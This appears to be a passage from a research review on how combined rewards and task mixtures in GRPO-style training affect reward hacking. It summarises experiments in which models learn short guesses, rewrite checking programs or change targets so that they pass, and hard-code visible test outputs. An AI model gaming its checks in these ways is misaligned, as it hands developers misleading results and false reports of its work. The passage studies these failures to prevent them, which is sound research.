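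The brevity reward did less damage when models had more room to reason. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, started giving short guesses early in training, recovered and then oscillated. It ended at an accuracy of 0.579, compared with 0.708 when rewarded for correctness alone. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on easier problems with a limit of 1,024 tokens, kept an accuracy of at least 0.55 under the summed reward by reasoning briefly instead of guessing.

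The reward for negative answers did more consistent harm. It ruined accuracy on both Llama models and on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model's accuracy kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run and then collapsed to 0.044, so a shorter run would have made the summed reward look safe.

Giving the auxiliary reward a lower weight does not always keep it from dominating. On the smaller model with the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5, and every run ended with an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% for the correctness reward alone. On the larger model, a weight of 0.1 worked, with a pass@4 of 0.616. *GDPO* also reports that an easy reward can dominate regardless of the weights.

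GRPO computes advantages by dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores. On a hard prompt where no response is correct, every score is either zero or the auxiliary weight, so the division cancels the weight. If only one of eight responses is a short guess, its advantage is 2.65 whether the brevity reward is 0.5 or 0.001. Reducing the auxiliary weight in a summed reward therefore helps only in groups that contain a correct response.

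Dr. GRPO skips the division and does not have this problem. In the mathematical model, it favours the full attempt whenever the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is below ρ. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1 and a primary weight of 0.9, it would do so on every prompt where ρ exceeds about 11%. Li and colleagues ran Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so the combination their analysis suggests is most promising, Dr. GRPO with a lower auxiliary weight, remains untested.

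They also tried a constraint that raised the weight on the auxiliary reward while fewer than half of the responses earned it and lowered the weight once more than half did. The weight reached zero about twenty steps later, and training continued on correctness alone. The smaller model still ended with a pass@4 of 0.140 on the brevity task and 0.035 with negative answers. By the time the weight reached zero, the model probably wrote so few real solutions that the correctness reward had little to reinforce. A constraint that set a minimum for correctness, instead of protecting the auxiliary reward, might do better.

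A KL penalty did not work either. A weak penalty did not stop the collapse, and a strong one kept accuracy close to its starting level. Rewarding only responses that earn both rewards also failed on the brevity task, because long correct solutions then earn nothing and only short guesses that happen to be right are reinforced.

### Standardising each reward separately

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation, that the reward with the larger variance wins. It proves that, for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between a reward and the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed rewards. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.1, and their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so GRPO mostly optimises the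 second reward. Standardising each reward before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

They tested this by training models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its Japanese readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 by leaving the text in English, and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the Chinese test, 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language to the readability score cut GRPO's share to about 1%. With that fix, which accounted for most of the improvement, a language-model judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

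MO-GRPO's failure in the tests by Li and colleagues is consistent with these results, because MO-GRPO corrects for differences in the rewards' spread, while the rewards in those tests differ in how easy they are to earn. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one short wrong guess, six long correct solutions and one long failure. The guess and the correct solutions have the same summed reward, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. MO-GRPO gives the guess +0.91 and each correct solution only +0.20, because the guess is the only short response and standardising magnifies rare successes.

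The theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, which sometimes avoids moving to the guess in the mathematical model. With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, it can maintain a policy of full attempts if η is above 0.18. At η = 0.2 and with the same starting policy as before, MO-GRPO stays with the full attempt, while GRPO and Dr. GRPO still move to the guess. If the starting policy guesses more often, MO-GRPO moves to the guess too.

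### Crediting the easy reward only after the hard one

Li and colleagues call their remedy Trust-Anchored Gating. For a primary reward P and an auxiliary reward A, the combined reward is

P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets how much the auxiliary reward matters. With λ = 1, a wrong response gets 0, a correct one gets 0.5, and one that is correct and brief gets 1. In the worked case the guess now earns 0.10 and the full attempt 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average dynamics then lead to the full attempt from any start, for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above zero and η is below 1. The idea of making an easy reward conditional on a harder one is not new, and *GDPO* already attributes it to earlier work. What Li and colleagues add is the proof and a way to choose the primary reward.

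On Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward, gating reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the sum. Its responses were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone, but pass@4 was five points lower and single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.503 to 0.438. On the smaller model, the share of responses that were short and wrong rose from about 7% to 39%, even though they received no reward. The model apparently shortened its responses even on problems that it could not solve briefly.

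Gating reduced accuracy more on Llama. With the brevity reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 0.766 to 0.627, not far above what the plain sum achieved. Gating also cannot fix errors in the correctness check, since every exploit that passes the check opens the gate.

To choose the primary reward, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and select the reward whose copy drifts least from the original. They measure drift as the KL divergence per token on the trained copy's own text. On the smaller model, drift was 3.47 for brevity and 0.29 for correctness. Measuring drift on the original model's text works poorly because the original almost never produces the exploit. An exploit that appears in 5% of the trained copy's responses can raise that version of the measure by at most about 0.05, however strange the exploit is.

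This procedure picked correctness as the primary reward in all of the paper's tests, but low drift does not show that a reward is important. In the three-action model, the procedure selects the reward whose best action was more common at the start. If the original model guessed 45% of the time and made full attempts only 5% of the time, brevity would become the primary reward. Developers who know which reward matters most can choose it directly.

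### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes a single prompt and a tabular policy, in which each action has its own adjustable number, so nothing learned on one prompt can affect another. In a language model, a habit of guessing that is rewarded on hard prompts could spread to easier ones where full attempts usually succeed. The tests are consistent with this spread but do not separate it from other explanations.

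The average dynamics also predict rare behaviour poorly. If a guess starts with a probability of one in a million, the average update raises that probability slightly at every step. In a real run, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight would contain a guess, and the run might well end before training reinforced one. Even a more common guess can take over very slowly. With η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and an initial guess rate of 1%, the takeover requires about a million updates.

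Li and colleagues checked the average dynamics against 300 simulations with sampled groups. GRPO's median time to 90% was 2,433 updates, compared with a predicted 2,416. The check used ρ = 1 and η = 0, a boundary case outside the theorem in which whichever action starts ahead wins. It also assumed that responses in a group succeed or fail independently. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points to evidence that groups with identical rewards, from which the model learns nothing, are more common than independence would imply.

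Continuous rewards change the conclusion more. A perceptual reward, for example, scores a picture by degree. Suppose a careful program is correct 70% of the time and its drawing scores 0.80 for similarity, while a careless one is correct 10% of the time and scores 0.95. The careful program wins by 1.50 to 1.05 when the two rewards are added, even though similarity is the easier score to earn. The careless one would win only if its lead in similarity exceeded its 0.60 deficit in correctness, as it would if the careful drawing scored 0.30.

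That comparison of averages holds for Dr. GRPO, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which brings the problem back on hard prompts. When every response in a group is wrong, only similarity varies, and the division magnifies the differences. A perceptual reward could therefore become the main influence on training for the hardest prompts, while correctness remains the main influence for the rest. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ichihara and colleagues tested a reward for images.

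An auxiliary reward can also stop affecting training. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that once every response earns the same auxiliary score, that score cancels out of the GRPO advantage. This may be why rewards for correct formatting often do little harm. A model can learn the format quickly, after which only correctness makes a difference to the relative rewards of its responses.

For task mixtures, to which the theorem does not directly apply, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, provide a better starting point. They analyse two tasks with two possible actions, where action 1 is right for the first task and action 2 for the second. Each task has parameters of its own, but the tasks share one parameter that makes an action more or less likely on both. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates, the first changes at the rate

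2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂),

and the second follows the same formula with the tasks swapped. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, the rates are −0.006 and +0.103. The stronger task improves while the weaker one gets worse, although both rewards are accurate.

The weaker task recovers as J₂ approaches 1, when the negative term vanishes and J₁ starts to rise, often after a long plateau. If the tasks share no parameters, learning one never lowers performance on the other. Schaul and colleagues find no such plateaus when they train the same system by supervised learning. This is somewhat at odds with Z.ai's report that its tasks interfered less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning.

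Under the same equations, an exploit might spread from one task to the other. Suppose action 2 is an exploit that the second task's verifier accepts. Learning it on that task makes it more likely on the first task as well. An accurate verifier on the first task would eventually reverse this change, but a verifier that also accepted action 2 would reinforce it.

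## Experiments on how jointly trained tasks affect one another

In Schaul and colleagues' equations, a task the model learns quickly can set back a slower one because the two share a parameter. Tasks in a language model share nearly all its parameters, so how one task affects another depends on its share of each update and on whether that share helps or harms the other task.

### Some tasks have much larger gradients

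Each update follows a gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space that raises the average reward fastest. In a task mixture, the update averages the gradients of all the tasks in the batch, so tasks with larger gradients influence it more. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and measured this influence.

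The experiments used two mixtures of tasks. The first combined programming-contest problems, mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, financial questions about tables and text (FinQA), and Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. The second contained only mathematics: simple arithmetic, MATH, and a harder set called DeepScaleR. Each prompt was equally likely to come from any task in the mixture, regardless of dataset size.

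On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared size of the gradient was up to 15 times as large for code as for MATH. In the second mixture, it was up to 33 times as large for arithmetic as for the other two tasks. The square root of 33 is about 5.7, so arithmetic was in effect training at a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high as the others. If the overall rate were lowered to suit arithmetic, the model would learn the other two tasks too slowly.

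Wu and colleagues tested whether the tasks with large gradients had the most to gain, which would make the imbalance reasonable. They measured the gain at a given step by comparing the average training reward just after it with the average just before. Code had the largest gradients in its mixture but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the smallest gains in its mixture in the second half of training.

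They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Under standard assumptions, the squared gradient is roughly proportional to how far a task is from its best achievable score, but the constant of proportionality differs between tasks. For example, if one task has a constant of 20 and 0.1 left to gain, and another has a constant of 1 and 0.5 left to gain, their squared gradients are about 2 and 0.5, so the task with less to gain has the larger gradient.

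Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often, which should raise average accuracy if gradient size indicates potential for improvement. The average fell in five of six comparisons and rose slightly in the other. It fell most for Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics mixture, where accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.6% on arithmetic but fell from 41.4% to 34.2% on DeepScaleR. Making the gradient imbalance worse is therefore a bad idea, but Wu and colleagues did not train with equalised gradients, so they did not test whether removing the imbalance would help.

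Task difficulty does not explain the imbalance in any simple way. Code, which dominated the first mixture, had the lowest final accuracy in that mixture on Qwen2.5-7B (49%), while arithmetic, which dominated the second, had the highest in its mixture. Gradients within a task tended to shrink as accuracy rose, but across tasks Wu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between gradient size and accuracy, prompt length or response length.

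The size of the advantages did not explain the unequal gradients either. Within a task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but at the same average advantage, FinQA produced much larger gradients than MATH. GRPO variants that rescale advantages can therefore balance them across two tasks and still leave the gradients very unequal. The gradient also depends on how much each response's probability changes with the parameters, and on whether the parameter updates from different responses add up or cancel out.

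An exploit that works on many prompts might produce changes that add up in this way, giving its task a large gradient. This is speculation, since Wu and colleagues did not measure hacking. They measured learning gains as increases in the training reward, so an exploit would have counted as a gain.

### Corrections for mixed rewards

Some corrections change the number by which training divides each advantage. For example, Feng and colleagues' EMA-GRPO divides by a running standard deviation for each task, computed with an exponential moving average. The average changes slowly, so one unusual batch has little effect on the divisor. However, the method can magnify small reward differences late in training, because the standard deviation falls if the model learns to score nearly the same on every response, whether honestly or through an exploit.

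Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VectorGym*, used a single divisor for the whole batch. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on four tasks involving SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. The model drew pictures from sketches, drew them from text, edited existing pictures and wrote captions. The first three tasks had perceptual rewards that compared the rendered picture with a target, and the caption reward measured how close the text was in meaning to a reference caption. For response i, the advantage was

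Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of its group's rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards in the batch.

Each batch contained 168 prompts with eight responses each, so the standard deviation came from 1,344 rewards. Suppose the two groups of four from the earlier GRPO example form one batch. The standard deviation of all eight scores is 0.413, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.81 and the best drawing gets 0.036. The correct answer has fifty times the weight of the best drawing, as it does under Dr. GRPO, because dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number doesn't change the tasks' relative weights. Batch normalization therefore avoids GRPO's inflation of trivial differences, but a task whose scores naturally vary little still gets little weight.

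The model's overall benchmark score rose from 58.7 to 66.1 after training. Rodriguez and colleagues did not compare batch normalization with ordinary GRPO, so the improvement could have come from the rewards, the data or the schedule, which moved from short responses to long ones.

They also did not test for exploits, although their captioning results give some indication of the risk. The trained model scored 79.8 on the similarity measure used as the reward, higher than every other model in the comparison, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 72.3. A language-model judge gave the trained model only 35.8, compared with 70.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The judge's score was up from 25.2 before training, so the captions probably improved, but the reward exaggerates how good they are relative to other models' captions.

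Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, apply the idea of separate scales within a single response. When a model answers a question about a picture, some steps describe the picture (perception) and others draw conclusions (reasoning). In the responses they labelled, 31% of steps were perception and 69% were reasoning. In addition to the usual reward for a correct answer, they rewarded steps that made the model more confident in the known correct answer.

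An earlier method put all the steps on one scale, with the lowest score at 0 and the highest at 1. If reasoning steps score from −2 to 8 and perception steps from 0 to 1, every perception step ends up between 0.2 and 0.3, so good and bad perception steps get similar scores. PDCR puts each kind of step on its own scale. To tell perception steps from reasoning steps without labels, it compares the probability of each step given the real picture with its probability given a blank white one, and a large difference suggests a perception step. This sorting agreed with the labels 76% of the time.

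On the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 52.9% with separate scales and 52.2% with one scale. Splitting the steps at random gave 52.3%, which suggests that the 0.7-point improvement came from identifying the right steps, though the improvement is small. Separate scales can also exaggerate small differences, as dividing by a group's standard deviation does. If all the perception steps score between 0.50 and 0.51, PDCR still stretches them from 0 to 1.

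PDCR might also reward a shortcut, because a step that merely asserts the correct answer could raise the model's confidence in that answer as much as a sound argument would. The reward for the final answer would not discourage this, since the answer is correct. Yoon and colleagues report accuracy and response length, but not how often the model hacks its reward.

### Removing conflicts between gradients

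Rescaling rewards cannot help much when two tasks push the same parameters in opposite directions. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that this happened often when they trained on mathematics and general chat together. An exact checker scored the mathematics, and a learned preference model scored the chat.

Gradient surgery, an older method that they adapted, removes from each task's gradient the part that opposes the other's. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. In that case, the method replaces gradient g₁ with

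g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

and does the same for g₂ with the roles swapped. Suppose that, for a model with two parameters, the mathematics gradient is (2, 0) and the chat gradient is (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (1, 1), which improves mathematics but has no immediate effect on chat. After surgery the gradients are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and their sum, (1, 2), improves both. Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module of the network, such as an attention block, so that a conflict in one module doesn't alter the update in another.

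| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, then chat | 27.9 | 39.7 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 21.5 | 42.0 |
| Both together | 25.9 | 40.4 |
| Both together, surgery on the whole network | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Both together, surgery by module | 30.2 | 44.9 |

The figures are average scores on benchmarks for mathematics, chat, instruction following, and general knowledge and logic. Surgery clearly improved on plain mixing, but the older version that treats the network as a whole achieved nearly all of that improvement.

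The first row of the table corresponds to the order StepFun used, with verifiable rewards first and preference rewards afterwards. That order did better than the reverse on Llama but worse on Qwen, so neither order is safe to recommend in general.

Most of the gain from surgery was in chat. On Qwen, the chat average rose from 38.0 to 50.6 and the mathematics average from 58.9 to 60.0. On Llama, mathematics scores fell slightly. Language models judge the chat benchmarks, and the training reward for chat also came from a learned model of preferences. If the judges and the reward model both favour the same superficial features, such as a confident tone, a model could raise both scores without becoming more helpful. Human ratings of the same responses would test this better than another automatic benchmark.

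Gradient surgery also doesn't change the relative sizes of gradients that don't conflict. The squared gradients of two such tasks can differ by a factor of 33, and the larger one will still dominate. The fairest test of whether any of these corrections reduces hacking would be to add a deliberately weak verifier to a mixture and compare hack rates with and without the correction. The published comparisons for *VectorGym*, PDCR and modular surgery measure performance instead.

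### When prompts share an exploit

The experiments so far show tasks competing for influence, but they do not trace an exploit from one prompt to another. *Wrong the Same Way* traces one in a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 100,000 parameters. The model learns the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9 and answers with one of the 100 two-digit strings from "00" to "99". The model and the set of answers are small enough that the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer throughout training.

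On each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied the share of prompts on which the verifier accepted a given error, which they call the error's universality. The settings ranged from a different accepted error for each of the 64 prompts to the same one for all 64, as if "17" were always marked correct. The verifier made the same number of mistakes at both extremes.

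The metric was the share of rewarded answers that were wrong, calculated for each prompt and then averaged. The starting model already gave these rewarded errors some probability because they made up 3% of the target in its earlier supervised training. Its accuracy was 44%, and 12.8% of its rewarded answers were wrong.

#### What training would do without sharing

The researchers compare their results with a simple prediction, which they call the filter baseline. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is the policy

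π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Two answers with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities cannot change. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the accepted error 10% of the time, strong training moves these towards 80% and 20%. The error becomes more common, but it still makes up a fifth of the rewarded answers. In this sense, the model inherits its hacking from the start.

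This baseline shows that a hack rate pooled across prompts can rise merely because the model passes more of its hard prompts. Suppose an easy prompt begins with 80% of its answers accepted, 5% of those wrongly, and a hard prompt begins with 10% accepted, half of those wrongly. The pooled hack rate is 10% of accepted answers. Once training gets nearly every answer accepted on both prompts, the pooled rate is 27.5%, although the share of accepted answers that are wrong has not changed on either prompt. In the multiplication experiment, filtering alone would have raised the pooled rate by 5.7 percentage points.

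#### How prompts affect one another

Real training takes small steps on parameters that all the prompts share. The following formula, which the researchers take from earlier work, gives the effect on an answer y to prompt x:

rate of change of log π(y | x) = (1/N) Σₓ′ Cov[r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′))].

The sum runs over all N prompts, including x, and y′ stands for the model's answers to prompt x′. K measures how much an update that makes y′ more likely on x′ also makes y more likely on x. The covariance is positive when the answers to x′ that earn more reward are also the ones whose reinforcement makes y more likely. If every prompt has its own parameters, K is zero between different prompts and only the term for x remains.

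The formula is easier to follow for a single wrong answer h that the model represents in a similar way on many prompts. Prompt x′ then contributes an amount proportional to

π(h | x′) · (r(x′, h) − V(x′)),

where V is the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts on that prompt. If h has a probability of 0.02 and V is 0.5, a prompt that accepts h contributes +0.01 and one that rejects it contributes −0.01. When V reaches 0.9, the contributions are +0.002 and −0.018, so one rejecting prompt cancels out nine accepting ones.

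An exploit h can therefore spread early in training and decline later as the model passes more prompts. A prompt where h would be rejected can help reduce it only if the model sometimes gives that answer there.

Gradient surgery could therefore help or hurt when one task rewards an exploit and another punishes it. The two tasks' gradients conflict, so surgery would remove part of the gradient that reinforces the exploit, but also part of the gradient that corrects it. Which effect is larger would depend on the case, and Cai and colleagues did not test this.

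#### What happened in training

Training on shared parameters suppressed errors that differed from prompt to prompt, but not an error common to all prompts. When the reward accepted a different error on each prompt, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 12.8% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same error on every prompt, that share ended at 16.0% on average, and accuracy ended at 84%.

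The average of 16.0% does not by itself show that training amplified the common error, because its standard error is five percentage points and one of the ten runs ended at 56%. The median was about 11%, slightly below the starting value.

The learning rate made a large difference. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of rewarded answers that were wrong. The first two columns of results come from training on exact averages over all possible answers, and the last two come from ordinary GRPO with groups of eight.

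| Learning rate | Exact, separate errors | Exact, common error | GRPO, separate errors | GRPO, common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 | −7.7 | +86.9 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 | not run | not run |

The common error always did better than the separate ones, but whether it grew or shrank depended on the learning rate. With the common error, the final reward was at least 0.996 in every setting in the table, so it could not be used to tell whether the model had mostly learned multiplication or mostly learned the accepted error. GRPO also amplified the common error at a learning rate where exact training barely changed it. The two methods differ in both sampling and division by the standard deviation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

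To check that sharing parameters caused the effect, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer. All copies started from the same point and took the same number of steps. Universality then made almost no difference. Even when every prompt accepted the same error, the wrong share fell by 9.0 percentage points and accuracy reached 96%. This is strong evidence that parameter sharing was the cause, because the shared and separate models had the same architecture and verifier.

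A second control kept the starting model fixed and changed only which prompts accepted the common error. The model was about equally likely to make that error on every prompt. Shared training suppressed the error even when half the prompts accepted it, and more strongly than training with separate parameters did. The suppression disappeared only when every prompt accepted the error. In the main experiment, however, the model made each error mostly on the prompts that accepted it, so there were fewer errors to correct on the other prompts.

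For a task mixture, this suggests that accurate verifiers on some tasks can protect other tasks from reward hacking, provided that the model tries the same exploit on both. For example, if a model gives vague answers that satisfy a weak judge and also gives vague answers to mathematics problems, the mathematics checker can discourage the habit by marking those answers wrong. If the model is vague only on the tasks with the weak judge, the mathematics checker can't correct it. This could help explain how a weak verifier can do damage in a mixture that also contains accurate ones, as in Zhipu AI's failed run, but nobody has measured the relevant quantities in a model of that size.

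#### Which verifier errors to fix first

The same reasoning affects how developers should repair a verifier. In another experiment, the verifier accepted the same error on all 64 prompts, plus a different error on each one. One repair made it reject the shared error, and the other made it reject all the separate ones. Both repairs corrected 64 mistakes, so they would be equal by a simple count.

Accuracy was 98.7% after removing the common error and 90.9% after removing the separate ones. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap to 38 percentage points. Some of the gap did not depend on sharing parameters, since a model with separate parameters for each prompt also had a gap of six points. The reward stayed at 0.973 or above after either repair, so again the difference would not have been visible from the reward.

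When the errors were separate, a strong KL penalty kept the wrong share at its starting value and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%, because it prevented training from suppressing the errors.

These results come from a tiny model with planted errors, each a single two-digit string. Exploits in language models are more varied, and two vague answers may share no words. The simplified formula is also approximate. It correctly predicted the direction of the influence from other prompts for 70% of the individual prompts the researchers checked, and the effects it leaves out were about as large as those it includes. The control with separate copies is more reliable evidence because it does not depend on the formula.

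### Transfer in language models

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (*Countdown-Code*, 2026) studied an exploit that works on every prompt in a task. The model receives a Countdown problem in one file and the program that checks the solution in another, and can edit both files. It can solve the problem, change the target number to an easier one, or rewrite the check so that it always passes. Khalifa and colleagues count a response as hacking if it passes the check without solving the original problem.

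They first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the actual task, even though the exploit was available throughout.

They then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The examples had been filtered to keep those that passed the check, which is common practice, but o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find a solution, so about 1.2% of the examples (fewer than 200) were hacks. The models still hacked at a rate close to zero after this fine-tuning, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to hack within 100 steps, and both ended with hacking rates above 96%.

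Other models reacted much less. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether the smaller models had been exposed to too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% hacks. Hacking started earlier when the share of hacks was higher. The final hacking rate for Llama-3.2-3B was about 80% with all three shares, while the rate for Qwen2.5-3B was about 19% with 5% hacks and roughly 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

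The filter baseline could also produce a rise from nearly zero to 96%, so the rise does not by itself show amplification. If a model hacks 1% of the time on a problem and almost never solves it honestly, hacks make up nearly all of its rewarded answers from the start. But filtering cannot make correct answers less common, because it increases the probability of every rewarded answer. Khalifa and colleagues report that some models abandoned correct solutions as hacking became dominant, which is better evidence that training favoured the exploit over honest solutions.

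The examples also affected which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always rewrote the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number.

Khalifa and colleagues report that the hacking spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems that the models had not trained on. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. These exploits differ from rewriting a check, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one edit. But the result depends partly on GPT-5-nano's judgement, and a model that is weak at programming may write a crude solution even if it never learned to cheat on other tasks.

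This transfer also differs from transfer within a task mixture, because HumanEval was used only for evaluation and no reward there could strengthen or weaken the exploit. In a mixture, the outcome would have depended on the verifier for these problems. A verifier that ran the hidden tests would have rejected most solutions that hard-coded the visible answers, while one that ran only the visible tests would have rewarded them.

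*Wrong the Same Way* offers universality as a possible explanation for why studies of language models disagree. Rewriting the check works on every Countdown problem, and reinforcement learning amplified that exploit. By contrast, a 2026 study by Chuyifei Zhang, which the paper summarises, looked at incomplete test suites, where each problem has its own gaps. Zhang found that the trained model's wrong programs were ones the original model had already produced. Both results fit the explanation, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis because neither study measured how much probability the model gave to each exploit on the prompts that accepted or rejected it. Universality cannot be the whole explanation, because the six models that did not learn to hack without contaminated examples could also have used the same edit on every prompt.

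## Experiments that vary task difficulty

In several cases described so far, models hacked when they had no honest way to earn the reward. *X-Coder*'s trained model, for example, mostly copied sample outputs into programs for problems it could not solve. These cases suggest that harder tasks lead to more hacking, but "difficulty" can mean at least three things.

A task can be difficult because honest attempts rarely succeed, because the exploit is hard to find or carry out, or because it is ambiguous which answer is correct or which methods are allowed. These can vary independently. For example, a research-level problem with its solution left in a nearby file combines a hard task with an easy exploit, while a borderline safety question may be easy to answer but have no agreed correct answer.

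### A hidden reward beside a visible task

The most direct training experiments are in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from an AI company. Its researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, to write short texts under strict rules. One prompt asked for five sentences about the benefits of exercise, all in lower case, without commas and with the word "energy" at least twice. It had nine rules in total. A program checked the rules to produce a visible reward v. A hidden reward h was 1 if the response contained the word "silver" and 0 otherwise. The reward used in training was

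(1 − w)v + wh,

where w is the weight of the hidden reward. The prompt never mentioned "silver", so the model could discover this reward only by happening to write the word.

The researchers kept the prompt the same and changed how the rules counted towards the visible reward. The table shows how long it took for half of the responses to contain "silver".

| Visible reward | Its value during training | Steps to 50% "silver" |
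|---|---|---|
| Every rule must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, slightly more slowly when the model had already solved the task, and most slowly when the model could still improve at it.

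Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between gradients. Training depends on differences in reward between responses. While the visible score varies, those differences mostly reflect how well each response follows the rules. Once every response has the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, the only remaining differences in reward come from "silver".

Suppose w is 0.1 and one response in a GRPO group of four contains "silver". If all four responses have a visible score of 1, the one with "silver" gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer gets among three wrong ones. If the visible scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the advantage ranges from −0.83 when the worst response contains the word to +1.53 when the best one does, and averages about +0.50 over the four possibilities.

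This difference comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, the response with "silver" is on average 0.075 above the group's mean in both cases, and the variation in the visible score only adds noise. Many optimisers also rescale the whole update, so a strong visible signal could still reduce the effect of the hidden one. But the competition between the two signals may depend on the training algorithm as well as on the task, and training with and without the division would test this.

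The explanation doesn't fit one result very well. The exploit became dominant 19 steps sooner when all the rules counted than when only seven did, even though the visible score improved more, by 0.28 rather than 0.18. This could easily be chance, because Prime Intellect reports no repeats for these figures. In a separate experiment, the same model reached the 50% mark at step 64 with no added system prompt. If the set-up otherwise matched the run that took 58 steps, chance can produce a difference of six steps, almost as large as the gap between 51 and 58. The evidence that an unreachable task speeds up the exploit is stronger than the evidence that an already solved one does, but both come from a very small model and runs of only 100 steps.

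#### Attempts to block the exploit

When the researchers also added a rule against words containing the letter "v", including "silver", the exploit spread faster. Prime Intellect argues that the rule limited how high the visible reward could go, because so many words contain a "v", and that once this reward stopped rising, the model could only increase the hidden one.

The penalty may also have been too small. If training averaged the new rule with nine others, breaking it lowered the reward by (1 − w)/10, while writing "silver" raised it by w. Using the word would then raise the total reward whenever w was above 1/11, or about 9%. A response that already contained "improve" or "have" had broken the rule anyway, so adding "silver" brought no further penalty. Setting the whole reward to zero when the rule was broken, as StepFun did for invented citations, would have removed the incentive.

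The exploit also took off sooner when the system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, at step 41 rather than step 64. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the word "not". If so, the instruction made the exploit easier to find. Counting how often the untrained model writes "silver" with and without the instruction would be a simple check.

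### How rare an exploit can be

An exploit's frequency before training is a rough measure of how hard it is to find. Prime Intellect varied this frequency by asking for stories about an ancient forest, with no other rules, and rewarding a different word in each run.

| Rewarded word | Share of responses before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
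| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% and was still rising when its run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows an exploit's growth but doesn't make it safe, and that training can amplify an exploit no matter how rare it is.

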